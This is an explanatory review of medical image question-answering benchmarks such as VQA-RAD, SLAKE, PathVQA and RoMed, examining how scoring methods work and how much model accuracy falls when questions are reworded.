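# Do High Scores on Medical Image Question Benchmarks Show Medical Knowledge? The Evidence from Reworded Questions

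## What medical image question benchmarks measure and why rewording matters

Medical visual question answering (medical VQA) is the task of answering a written question about a medical image. Most systems that do this today are vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and produce text. A typical item pairs a chest X-ray with the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The model replies "yes" or "no", and a program compares the reply with the test makers' reference answer. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Researchers gather hundreds or thousands of such items into benchmarks, and developers publish their models' accuracy as a sign of what the models can do in medicine.

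Some models answer an item correctly and then get it wrong when the question is reworded. For example, a model that correctly answered "yes" to one wording may answer "no" to "Does this film show a pneumothorax?", although the film and the correct answer are the same. If a radiologist did that, a colleague would doubt that the first answer came from knowing anything about the patient's lung. Whether the same doubt is fair to the models, and how many points their scores should be lowered by, depends partly on what the benchmarks contain and how they award points.

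### The standard datasets

VQA-RAD is the oldest of the three datasets that most papers use. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, recruited 15 clinical trainees to write it. The trainees looked at 315 images from an open archive of teaching cases: 107 chest X-rays, 104 CT or MRI slices of the head and 104 CT slices of the abdomen. They wrote questions as they would ask a colleague, but each question had to be answerable from the image alone and have only one correct answer. The dataset contains 3,515 questions, some of them rewordings of others.

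The questions fall into 11 types, including imaging method, slice plane and organ size. The most common type asks whether something is present, as the pneumothorax question does. Of the questions the trainees composed freely, 58% are closed, with fixed answer choices such as yes or no, and 42% are open, with free-text answers. The answers to the freely composed yes/no questions are almost evenly split, with 405 "yes" and 406 "no", so a program that always gives the same answer scores about 50% on them.

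SLAKE also covers radiology. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), a review, reports that it has 642 images and 14,028 questions in English and Chinese. Doctors chose ready-made questions or rewrote them, according to an earlier survey, *Medical Visual Question Answering* (2021). This probably makes the phrasing more uniform than in VQA-RAD. Most score tables report results on the English test portion, which has 1,061 questions about 96 images.

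PathVQA covers pathology, the study of diseased tissue, rather than radiology. In *Pathological Visual Question Answering*, He, Wei and colleagues (2020) wanted questions like those in the American Board of Pathology's certification exam, but expert pathologists were too expensive to hire as question writers. So they took 4,998 images from two textbooks and a digital library and generated 32,795 questions from the captions. About half (49.8%) are yes/no questions, and most of the rest begin with "what". Medical professionals checked the results, though He and colleagues concede that some errors may remain that only very experienced pathologists would catch.

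Newer sets are larger or harder. According to *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026), OmniMedVQA draws 127,995 multiple-choice questions on 118,010 images from 73 existing datasets. Other sets resemble the exams that students and doctors take. MMMU-Med has college-level questions about medical figures, and MedXpertQA, which is intended to be expert level, has 2,000 questions that include images. Exams measure something slightly different, since their questions often require knowledge beyond the image, such as how common a disease is or what treatment comes next. Lau and colleagues decided against using exam questions in VQA-RAD for this reason.

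### How an answer earns its points

Closed questions are easy to score, since a program only has to find the "yes" or the "no" in the reply. Open questions are harder. Suppose the question is "Which lobe is the lesion in?", the reference answer is "right upper lobe" and the model replies "right lung". Four common methods give that reply four different marks:

- Exact match gives it 0, because the two strings differ.
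- Recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, gives it one third, because only "right" appears.
- Token F1 gives it 0.4. This measure combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own words that appear in the reference (here one half).
- Lau and colleagues, who marked answers by hand, gave this reply half a point.

Word counting also fails on synonyms. *PeFoMed* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists a case where the reference answer is "both", the model's answer is "bilateral", and every word-based measure gives a score of zero. Many recent papers therefore use a second language model to judge whether open answers match the reference in meaning.

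These choices change published scores a lot. *MedMO* (2026) reports that its medical model scores 86.4% on closed questions in VQA-RAD and 68.0% on all questions. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, has an accuracy of 71.6% on VQA-RAD in one developer's table and a token F1 of 49.9, about 22 points lower, in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

Part of that gap may come from the choice of test questions. Lau and colleagues picked their 300 free-form test questions at random, added 151 rewordings, and left the rest for training. Because each image has about ten questions, a random draw puts questions about the same image in both the training and test sets, so a model can be tested on images it trained on. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), Google's journal paper on MedGemma, used a different split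 to avoid this. Others keep the official split. VQA-RAD scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers use different metrics or splits.

### Scores in late 2026

The widest recent comparison is *Sage-Med* (Hu, Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which tested its own model, Sage-Med-Preview, and 77 others under a common protocol. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models, in percent, on the two radiology sets. GPT-4o and GPT-6.2-Sol are general-purpose models from OpenAI; the other three are medical models.

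| Model | VQA-RAD | SLAKE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-6.2-Sol | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| Hulu-Med-235B | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| ClinFusion-8B | 74.9 | 91.9 |
| Sage-Med-Preview | 76.5 | 88.1 |

The highest scores in the comparison are Hulu-Med's 85.6% on VQA-RAD and ClinFusion-8B's 91.9% on SLAKE. Sage-Med-Preview scores 95.5% on OmniMedVQA. PathVQA is harder for most models. *MedUAG* (2026) lists 17 models on all four benchmarks, and none scores above 55.5% on PathVQA, though the best PathVQA score in *Sage-Med* is 73.8%. Small differences between scores mean little, since a score of 80% on a test of 451 questions has a sampling error of nearly four points in either direction.

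The exam-style sets rank the models differently. GPT-6.2-Sol averages 86.2% on MMMU-Med and the harder MMMU Pro-Med, and none of the 22 medical models that Hu and colleagues compared with it exceeds 57.2%. Yet several of those medical models beat it on VQA-RAD or SLAKE. On the 2,000 image questions of MedXpertQA, Sellergren and colleagues measured 67.5% for OpenAI's 2025 model o3 and 33.0% for their own MedGemma 27B. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives the later Gemini 3 Pro a score of 74.4% on MedXpertQA's text and image questions together.

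Hu and colleagues suspect that training data explains why a model that does so much worse on exams would do better on VQA-RAD. Two model families from Alibaba, ClinFusion and Lingshu, average 75.7% across VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, almost 15 points above the mean of all models. Across 15 specialised image benchmarks, their lead shrinks to 4.5 points. Hu and colleagues think these families saw a great deal of radiology and pathology question answering in training. That could have taught them real radiology, which would help little with dental films or fetal ultrasound, or patterns specific to a few old datasets. The scores alone don't show which it was.

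Sellergren and colleagues raise a related concern about their field. Newer models keep scoring higher on the older benchmarks, which may reflect progress. But those benchmarks are public and developers use them constantly, so test questions may have leaked into training data. Models may also be close to the highest achievable score on some of them.

### What a correct answer can rest on

To answer "Is there a pneumothorax?" properly, a model needs to know medical facts, read the image and understand the question. It has to know what a pneumothorax is, and that on an X-ray it tends to appear as a dark region without the fine markings of lung tissue, often with a thin line where the lung's edge has pulled away. It then has to find that line on this particular X-ray, where it may be faint or run behind a rib. It also has to understand the question well enough to look for the right thing and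 to answer "yes" if a pneumothorax is present and "no" if it is absent.

SLAKE makes part of this distinction by labelling each question as vision-only or knowledge-based. For the knowledge-based questions, it includes a small database of medical facts, such as the heart's function of promoting blood flow. A question about where an organ lies in the image mostly tests the ability to read the image, while a question about what that organ does also tests knowledge of a fact the image doesn't contain.

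A single accuracy figure combines results from different kinds of question, and a model can do much better on some kinds than on others. In the 2018 results on VQA-RAD, one of the models that Lau and colleagues trained correctly answered 78.6% of the open questions about imaging method, 72.7% of those about the plane of the slice, 22.1% of those about position, and none of those about abnormalities. Its overall score on open questions was 25.4%, which does not show how much better it was at recognising the kind of picture than at finding anything wrong in it. Models have improved enormously since then, but the scoring still combines questions of very different medical importance.

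A model can also answer correctly without relying on any of the three. It may guess, and a guess on a yes/no question is right half the time. Or it may follow a language prior, a tendency to answer from regularities in the text without using the image. For example, if "yes" is usually the right answer to questions that mention a certain finding, a model can learn to answer "yes" whenever that finding is mentioned.

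Rewording is an attractive test because it changes only the words of a question, while the image and the medical facts stay the same. For the test to work, the new question must be a true paraphrase, with the same meaning and the same correct answer for every possible image. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Has part of the lung collapsed?" would get the same answer on many films, but they aren't paraphrases. A pneumothorax is air outside the lung, and a lung can collapse without it when something blocks an airway. A model that answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second may be reading such a film correctly.

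A flip is a change in the model's answer when only the wording of the question changes. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to every wording of a question, whether or not that answer is correct. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "yes" to everything never flips. On VQA-RAD's free-form yes/no questions, that program would be right 405 times out of 811.

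Published scores rarely involve any such test. They come from one wording of each question, often with instructions that the developers have tuned. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* describes trying out prompts by hand on training and validation questions to find ones that worked well, and reports that changing the prompt sometimes had a significant effect on scores. This is ordinary practice and a fair way to measure each model's best performance, but the headline score then describes performance under a favourable wording of the instructions.

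### The argument from rewording

The case against the scores can be put in three lines:

1. Someone who knows the answer to a question about an image gives that answer under any equivalent wording.
2. Models sometimes answer one wording correctly and an equivalent wording incorrectly.
3. So some of their correct answers did not come from knowledge.

A benchmark gives full credit for those answers. If the argument holds, accuracy overstates what the models know, by an amount that depends on how often such failures happen. A model could still know a great deal and get only a tenth of its points some other way. Answers that stay correct after rewording don't prove knowledge either, since they can also come from a language prior.

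A model may change its answer to a reworded question for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. The two wordings may not be equivalent, in which case a different answer may be correct. The scoring program may mark a good reply as wrong because it contains an unexpected word. Or the model may have the knowledge but fail to express it under one of the wordings. People who freeze in an oral exam still know their anatomy, and if models can fail in a similar way, knowing the answer does not guarantee giving it under every wording.

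The model may also have guessed the original answer. The conclusion that the answer did not come from knowledge would then still hold for that item, but the rewording may not have caused the failure. Many models generate their answers with some randomness, so asking the identical question twice might also have changed the answer.

### Accuracy and flips

Most experiments on rewording report either a change in accuracy or a rate of flips. The two can seem to contradict each other because rewording turns some correct answers wrong and corrects some wrong ones.

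A model might answer 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly in their original wording. When the questions are reworded, it might get 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right in the original wording | 70 | 10 (broken) | 80 |
| Wrong in the original wording | 10 (repaired) | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

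The change in accuracy is repaired minus broken, 10 − 10 = 0, so the model scores 80% both times and appears perfectly robust. The number of flips is repaired plus broken, 10 + 10 = 20, so the model changed its mind on a fifth of the questions. Only 70 answers were right both times. (Sixty known answers and forty coin tosses would give these same figures on average.)

When a paper reports both accuracies and the number of flips on yes/no questions, the number of answers that were right both times follows from them:

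right both times = (right before + right after − flips) ÷ 2

If a model scores 80 out of 100 both before and after rewording, and 20 answers flip between right and wrong, then it answered (80 + 80 − 20) ÷ 2 = 70 questions correctly both times. We can't work out this number from the two scores alone. It would be 80 with no flips and 60 with 40 flips, the most possible. An unchanged score after rewording is therefore weak evidence that the answers were stable. A large fall in accuracy is more informative, because the number of flips must be at least as large as the change in the score.

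The sum of repaired and broken answers equals the number of flips only when a question has two possible answers. On a multiple-choice question, a model can also flip from one wrong option to another, which doesn't change its accuracy. With free text, someone must first decide what counts as a different answer, because a change from "both" to "bilateral" alters the wording but not the meaning.

The flip rate also depends on how researchers count flips. They often write several paraphrases of each question, and can then report either the share of original-paraphrase pairs in which the answer flips or the share of questions with at least one flip. Suppose each of 100 questions has five paraphrases, and the answer flips in 50 of the 500 pairs. The flip rate per pair is 10%. The rate per question could be as low as 10%, if the same ten questions flip under all five paraphrases, or as high as 50%,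 if fifty questions flip once each. Adding paraphrases can raise the rate per question but never lower it, even if the model stays the same.

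## Rewordings written by people: VQA-Rephrasings and VQA-RAD

The first large test of rewording used everyday photographs from VQA v2.0, then the main benchmark for questions about such pictures. The best models scored in the high 60s on it. To find out whether those models understood the questions, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) created VQA-Rephrasings in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They randomly chose one question for each of the 40,504 images in the benchmark's validation set and had people write three rewordings of it, 121,512 in all.

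One person saw the original question with its correct answer and reworded the question so that the answer stayed the same. A second person compared the two questions and rejected the new one if it was ungrammatical or could plausibly have a different answer. About 1% of the rewordings (1,320) failed this check, and people wrote replacements for them. In an earlier trial on 50 questions, the annotators did best when the instructions showed them only examples of bad rewordings.

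Shah and colleagues then tested four models, including the winner of the field's 2017 challenge and a version of the 2018 winner. All four lost between 9 and 12 points of accuracy on the reworded questions. Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar style. The models had trained on VQA v2.0, so the original questions resembled their training data, but other people wrote the reworded ones, which tended to be longer.

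### The consensus score

Shah and colleagues defined the consensus score, CS(k), to measure whether a model answers the same question correctly each time it is reworded, which average accuracy on the rewordings doesn't show. Each question has a set of wordings, including the original. CS(k) is the share of all subsets of k wordings from that set in which the model answers every wording correctly. The dataset's score is the average over all questions.

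Suppose a question has four wordings, and a model answers A, B and C correctly and D incorrectly.

| k | Subsets of k wordings | Subsets with every answer correct | CS(k) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3 (A, B, C) | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 (AB, AC, BC) | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 (ABC) | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

CS(1) is the average share of wordings answered correctly, while CS(4) gives credit only if all four answers are correct. Despite its name, the score doesn't reward agreement alone, so a model that gives the same wrong answer four times gets zero for every k.

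These are the results that Shah and colleagues published, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUTAN | 59.08 | 46.87 | 56.68 | 43.63 | 38.94 | 32.76 |
| BUTD | 61.51 | 51.22 | 60.55 | 46.96 | 40.54 | 34.47 |
| Pythia | 64.08 | 54.20 | 63.43 | 52.03 | 45.94 | 39.49 |
| BAN | 64.97 | 55.87 | 64.88 | 53.08 | 47.45 | 39.87 |

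(CS(1) is higher than the two accuracies would suggest because the marking is more generous. VQA v2.0 gives partial credit for an answer that only a few human annotators gave, and the consensus score counts any credit at all as correct.)

Pythia's CS(4) of 39.49% is about halfway between two extremes. If Pythia had always answered the four wordings of a question either all correctly or all incorrectly, its CS(4) would equal its CS(1), about 63%. If every question had been equally hard and Pythia's results on the four wordings had been independent, its CS(4) would be 0.634 to the fourth power, or 16%. Of Pythia's correct answers, 38% (1 − 39.49 ÷ 63.43) were to questions that it got wrong in at least one other wording.

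The published scores can't all be exact, though. By definition, the share of questions with exactly two correct wordings is 6 × (CS(2) − 2 × CS(3) + CS(4)). This gives an impossible −12% for BAN, and negative shares for MUTAN and Pythia too. Errors of about a point would be enough to explain this, and the scores fall by 24 to 26 points from CS(1) to CS(4), so the main finding still holds.

Later results are better evidence that accuracy and stability are different things. Shah and colleagues trained BAN to generate a question from its own answer and then give the generated question the same answer. This raised BAN's CS(4) from 39.87% to 48.18%. A year later, Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020), in *Contrast and Classify*, reached 53.99% with a newer type of model and a training method that makes a model's internal representations of a question and its paraphrases more similar. Over these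 two steps, CS(4) rose by 14 points, while accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2.0 validation questions rose by less than one point, from 66.04% to 66.98%.

Most of the second gain had little to do with training on rewordings, since the new model had a CS(4) of 51.82% before Kant and colleagues trained it on any. It processed the questions with a language model already trained on a great deal of text, so the older models had probably failed partly because they misinterpreted unfamiliar phrasing. The new model also had newer image features, which may account for some of the gain. A model that misinterprets a question may still be able to recognise what is in the picture, so failing a reworded question doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge.

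### The rewordings inside VQA-RAD

VQA-RAD has included rewordings written by clinical trainees since its release in 2018. Each trainee first wrote free-form questions about 20 images. Lau and colleagues then paired the trainees at random and gave each of them another trainee's images and questions to answer and reword. These rewordings therefore came from a second person with medical training, who might use different terms. The trainees also fitted the questions into templates.

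VQA-RAD's 3,515 questions consist of 1,515 free-form questions, 733 rewordings and 1,267 template versions. Researchers normally train and test models on only the first two kinds, 2,248 questions in total, so rewordings make up about a third of the benchmark as it is used. The test set contains 151 of the rewordings, along with their originals, and the training set contains the other 582.

This split is a problem for anyone who wants to use VQA-RAD to test rewording. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), a paper from Google, counts 202 images that appear in both the training and test sets. It adds that some test questions are paraphrases of training questions and have the same answers. A model that gets one of these questions right may have memorised the answer in training.

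Lau and colleagues measured agreement between people. The second trainee also answered the question while rewording it, so Lau and colleagues could compare the two trainees' answers for 1,691 questions. The agreement score (an F1, where 1 is perfect) averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 across seven pairs of trainees. Even people with medical training did not always give matching answers when they saw the same image and caption.

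Some of the pairs were also never meant to match exactly. Lau and colleagues accepted what they called loose agreement, which includes three kinds of change:

- Inversion: "Are there abnormal findings in the lower lung fields?" becomes "Are the lower lung fields normal?", and the correct answer switches from yes to no or the reverse.
- Conversion: an open question such as "How would you describe the abnormalities?" becomes a closed one about a particular feature.
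- Subsumption: "Is the heart seen in the image?" becomes a question about whether the heart is on the left. In the rare patient whose heart is on the right, the answers differ.

None of these is a strict paraphrase. A model should change its answer when a question is inverted, but a program that counts every change as a flip would penalize it for doing so.

Lau and colleagues also tested rewording themselves, comparing the answers of one of their trained models, MCB_RAD, on the 151 matched pairs in the test set. The model answered the two wordings differently in 48 pairs, or 31.8%. For example, it correctly answered "yes" to "Is the heart enlarged?" but answered "no" to "Is cardiomegaly present?" about the same film, although cardiomegaly is the medical word for an enlarged heart.

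We can't conclude much from the 31.8%. The model scored 60.6% on closed free-form questions, where answering "no" every time scored 48.9%, so many of its answers were probably guesses. Some of the 48 differences are also harmless. On one pair about a liver lesion, the model answered "normal" to one wording and "no" to the other, which amounts to the same thing. The cardiomegaly pair is more interesting because the rewording, unlike the original, tests whether the model knows what "cardiomegaly" means. That is basic medical knowledge, but a model can lack it and still be good at judging the size of a heart.

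### What one accuracy figure hides

The usual VQA-RAD score counts each of the 451 test questions separately, even when two are wordings of the same question. A model that gets 80% of the 302 paired questions right may therefore have answered both wordings correctly in anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs.

Treating the wordings as separate items also makes the test look bigger than it is. If a model always gets both wordings of a pair right or both wrong, the second wording adds no information and the question counts twice. For a model that scores 80%, the sampling error is then nearly five points in either direction, compared with nearly four for 451 unrelated questions. Both problems would be easy to fix, because the dataset records which questions are rewordings. Developers could publish the share of pairs answered correctly both times next to the usual accuracy.

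### Counting only questions that survive every version

Researchers working on written medical exams recently adopted a stricter way of counting. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) took multiple-choice questions from three standard text-only sources and gave each to 11 language models in seven versions. One version is the original, and one drops the answer options so that the model must reply in free text. The other five move the correct option to position D, remove the option letters, label the options with Roman numerals, ask for the three incorrect options, or replace the correct option with "None of the provided options".

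ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. It equals the consensus score with k set to the number of versions. ReCon is the share of questions for which the model makes the same choice in all seven versions, correct or not. The table gives both, in percent, for five of the models, next to their average accuracy over the seven versions. The last two columns leave out the "None of the provided options" version.

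| Model | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon | ReAcc, six versions | ReCon, six versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4 | 58.0 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 54.1 | 61.2 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 45.6 | 50.7 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 26.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 24.9 | 30.8 |

The ReAcc of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, is 26 points below its average accuracy. The gap shrinks to 15 points without the version in which the correct option is missing. GPT-5-mini scores only 64.1% on that version, and ReAcc can never be higher than the accuracy on the hardest version. Noticing that no option is right is arguably harder than picking the right one, so failing to notice this is weak evidence that the model answered the original question without medical knowledge.

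One of the main findings depends on the same version. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical training does not make models more reliable, and with all seven versions MedGemma-4B does have a lower ReAcc than Gemma-3-4B, the general model it is built on. With the other six versions, all three medical models in the study, including MedGemma-4B, have a higher ReAcc than their general counterparts.

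The main limit of these numbers as evidence about rewording is that the wording of the question hardly changes. Cocchieri and colleagues leave paraphrases to future work. They also ran each version only once, and the models that reason before answering ran with their usual randomness, so some of the disagreement might have appeared even if they had asked the identical question seven times. Their way of counting can still be applied to medical images.

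### People or machines as writers

Good rewordings take clinicians a lot of time to write. VQA-RAD took 60 hours of specialists' time, or about a minute per question. At that pace, a medical set with as many rewordings as VQA-Rephrasings would take about 2,000 hours, not counting the time to check them.

Machines can reword questions far more cheaply than people can. Kant and colleagues used back-translation, in which a program translates a question into another language and back. They used 88 pairs of translation models and got 27 different rewordings per question, with no human work on the individual questions. They used a language model to score how similar each rewording was to the original, and kept up to three of those that scored at least 0.95 out of 1.

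Even this strict filter let errors through. It kept "What is the meaning of the oven?" as a rewording of "What is in the oven?" It also favours small changes, such as "What's" for "What is", which hardly test a model. Shah and colleagues also had trouble with invalid rewordings, in their case from a model that generates questions. When they trained Pythia to answer all the generated questions consistently, its accuracy fell from 65.78% to 62.08%, which they attribute to the invalid rewordings. After they filtered these out, accuracy recovered to 66.03%.

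People reword questions more freely than automatic systems do, but they can also change the meaning. One group in VQA-Rephrasings contains both "Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats?" and "Are there more yachts or fishing boats?" The two questions have the same answer for the photograph in the dataset, which is all the annotators' first instruction required, but a harbour that caters to yachts can be full of fishing boats for a day. A strict paraphrase must have the same answer for every possible image, so pairs written by people still need checking. Today's language models write much better rewordings than the systems of 2019 and 2020 did, and larger medical tests have mostly used them to produce rewordings in greater numbers.

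## RoMed: large score losses in models trained on the benchmarks

RoMed, one of these larger tests, comes from *Knowing or Guessing?*, a paper that Jiang, Chen and colleagues presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in September 2025. They had AI models reword the questions in VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, which gave them 144,000 questions for training and testing. Two versions of a medical vision-language model that scored well on the original test questions did much worse on the reworded ones. The paper concludes that accuracy on the existing benchmarks may not reliably reflect what medical models know.

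### How the AI models wrote the variants

For each original question, RoMed has one variant at the word level, one at the sentence level and one at the semantic level. Jiang and colleagues describe the word level as fine-grained and the other two as coarser. Going by the names, a word-level variant swaps single words, a sentence-level variant rebuilds the sentence, and a semantic-level variant puts the content in a new way. Three models produced them in four steps:

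1. HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B, a medical vision-language model, wrote a caption for the image.
2. HuatuoGPT-o1, a text-only model built for medical reasoning, took the caption, the question and the answer, and wrote out reasoning that connects them.
3. GPT-4o combined this material and wrote the three variants, each with an answer.
4. GPT-4o then checked that the variants drew on the same medical knowledge as the original question and needed nothing beyond it.

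GPT-4o wrote new answers for the reworded questions, although a true paraphrase wouldn't need one. Its check required only the same knowledge, not the same meaning, so inverted questions like those in VQA-RAD could pass. A semantic-level variant could also ask about something the original answer doesn't settle. GPT-4o would then have had to take the new answer from another model's caption or its own reading of the image. In the same paper, it scores only 64.0% on the closed questions of VQA-RAD.

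Someone who knows the medicine should still answer most such variants correctly, so RoMed can work as a test of knowledge. It measures the effect of rewording less cleanly, because a variant may be a different and harder question. Recall could also fall just because the reference answers changed. If GPT-4o wrote longer reference answers than the benchmark's, a model that answers in the benchmark's terse style would match a smaller share of their words.

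Jiang and colleagues do not report that people checked the reworded questions. *When to Trust the Answer* (2025), which covers questions about surgical images, is more tightly controlled. It rewords only 35 question templates, but it keeps every image and answer the same, and the researchers checked by hand that each paraphrase kept the clinical meaning.

### Scores on the original and reworded questions

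The test used LLaVA-Med, which Li, Wong and colleagues (*LLaVA-Med*, 2023) built at Microsoft around a language model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Jiang and colleagues replaced that language model with a smaller one, either StableLM (1.7 billion parameters) or Phi2 (2.7 billion). They fine-tuned both versions on the benchmarks' training questions, with nine passes through the data. The StableLM and Phi2 sizes come from *Med-MoE* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author.

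The table gives recall on open questions and accuracy on closed questions, in percent.

| Language model | Benchmark | Recall, original | Recall, RoMed | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, RoMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StableLM | VQA-RAD | 51.6 | 26.5 | 75.4 | 61.9 |
| StableLM | SLAKE | 82.2 | 52.1 | 82.7 | 72.1 |
| StableLM | PathVQA | 33.2 | 22.3 | 89.5 | 68.4 |
| Phi2 | VQA-RAD | 54.5 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 63.9 |
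| Phi2 | SLAKE | 82.1 | 60.1 | 86.5 | 71.9 |
| Phi2 | PathVQA | 34.0 | 19.2 | 90.4 | 64.1 |

Every score fell by 11 to 30 points. The 40% decline in recall reported in the abstract must be relative to the original score, since no score fell by 40 points. The largest drop on closed questions was the Phi2 version's, from 90.4% to 64.1% on PathVQA. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions, so the model lost about two thirds of its margin above chance.

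Differences between training runs are too small to explain this. The same group had already trained a version of LLaVA-Med with Phi2 for *Med-MoE*, and that version's original scores are all within about three points of those in the table. On closed questions, the version with Phi2, the larger of the two language models, lost more than the StableLM version on all three benchmarks.

The paper reports RoMed scores only for these two versions of one model. For GPT-4o and several other vision-language models, it gives only the original scores. Jiang and colleagues' broader statement about current medical models therefore goes well beyond what they measured.

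### How many correct answers failed

The averages that Jiang and colleagues published set limits on the share of correct answers that failed after rewording, but aren't enough to calculate it exactly.

Out of every 100 closed questions in PathVQA, the Phi2 version answered 90.4 correctly in the original wording and 64.1 in an average variant. The difference of 26.3 is the number of answers that rewording changed from right to wrong minus the number it changed from wrong to right. Only 9.6 answers were wrong originally, so between 0 and 9.6 became right and between 26.3 and 35.9 became wrong, which is 29% to 40% of the originally correct answers. The same calculation gives 20% to 45% on VQA-RAD and 17% to 32% on SLAKE.

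These limits assume that the RoMed scores come from variants alone. If the test also includes the original wordings, accuracy on the variants was even lower. With one original for every three variants, accuracy on the PathVQA variants would be about 55%, barely better than guessing.

Even the lower limits are high, but they don't show whether a few questions fail under all three variants or many fail under one. The consensus score from VQA-Rephrasings would distinguish these cases, and RoMed's groups of variants are well suited to it.

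### A consistency measure with impossible values

Jiang and colleagues measured consistency in two other ways, the mean absolute deviation (MAD) and the coefficient of variation (CV). For a group of N wordings with scores x₁ to x_N, mean μ and standard deviation σ, they are:

MAD = (|x₁ − μ| + … + |x_N − μ|) ÷ N

CV = σ ÷ μ × 100%

The paper defines x as the model's answer. "Yes" isn't a number, so x is presumably 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a recall value in between. Suppose a model answers a share p of the wordings correctly. The mean is then p, each correct answer lies 1 − p away from it, and each wrong answer lies p away. This gives

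MAD = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.5. Partial scores between 0 and 1 can't push it higher. So MAD can never exceed 50%, and with three wordings it can't exceed 44.4%.

The reported values before the remedy are 52.1, 51.5 and 58.6 for the StableLM version and 55.8, 49.0 and 58.4 for the Phi2 version. Five of the six are impossible under the paper's definition, so either Jiang and colleagues computed something else or the table contains errors.

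CV has a different weakness because it divides by the mean. It is undefined when every answer in a group is wrong, and it depends heavily on accuracy. A model that gets three of four wordings right has a CV of 58%, while one that gets one of four right has a CV of 173%, even though the answers split three to one in both cases.

According to the abstract, the remedy improved consistency by 50%, but in the paper's table MAD fell by 18% to 28% and CV by 9% to 29%. Neither measure can support a strong conclusion, but the losses in accuracy and recall don't depend on them.

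### Consistency and contrastive training

The remedy, which Jiang and colleagues call CCL, changes the loss, the number that training tries to make small. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is high when the model gives low probability to the reference answer. For an image I, a question q and an answer made of the tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to y_T, it is

L(q) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, I, q).

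CCL's consistency term adds up this loss for the original question and its three variants:

L_consistency = L(q) + L(q_word) + L(q_sentence) + L(q_semantic)

The consistency term is ordinary fine-tuning on four wordings at once. Despite its name, it never compares the model's answers with each other. The paper's results support this, because training with the consistency term alone gives the same scores on all six measures as ordinary training on the variants. The formula also has a single answer y for all four wordings, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that GPT-4o wrote an answer for each variant.

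The contrastive term does connect the wordings. It averages the model's internal activations over the whole input, which gives a list of numbers H for the original question and Hₚ for each variant p. Other questions in the same training batch give lists Hⱼ. With sim for the cosine similarity of two lists and τ for a constant that sets how sharply differences count, the term is

L_contrastive = −Σₚ log [ exp(sim(H, Hₚ)/τ) ÷ (exp(sim(H, Hₚ)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(H, Hⱼ)/τ)) ].

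The loss is small when a question's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of unrelated questions. For example, take τ = 0.1 and one unrelated question. If the similarity is 0.9 to a variant and 0.5 to the unrelated question, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss for that variant is 0.02. If both similarities are 0.7, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The full loss is the average of the two terms, (L_contrastive + L_consistency) ÷ 2.

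The next table shows how the Phi2 version did on RoMed after each kind of training, as recall / accuracy in percent.

| Training | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original questions only | 35.6 / 63.9 | 60.1 / 71.9 | 19.2 / 64.1 |
| Consistency term only | 40.7 / 65.0 | 62.3 / 73.5 | 20.3 / 64.9 |
| Contrastive term only | 44.5 / 74.6 | 65.1 / 74.6 | 24.6 / 70.0 |
| Both terms | 54.1 / 81.4 | 70.4 / 82.7 | 32.7 / 82.8 |

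Ordinary training on the variants raised accuracy by less than two points on every benchmark, while training with both terms raised it by 11 to 19 points. Scores on the original questions improved too, from 79.8% to 88.2% on VQA-RAD's closed questions but only from 90.4% to 90.7% on PathVQA's. Doubling the number of training variants added at most about one point.

The contrastive term contains no answers, only information about which questions belong together. If that alone raises accuracy on VQA-RAD's reworded questions by almost 11 points, the model had probably already learned what it needed to answer them but didn't apply it to the new wording. What it had learned may not be medical knowledge, though, since a language prior could carry over to new wordings in the same way.

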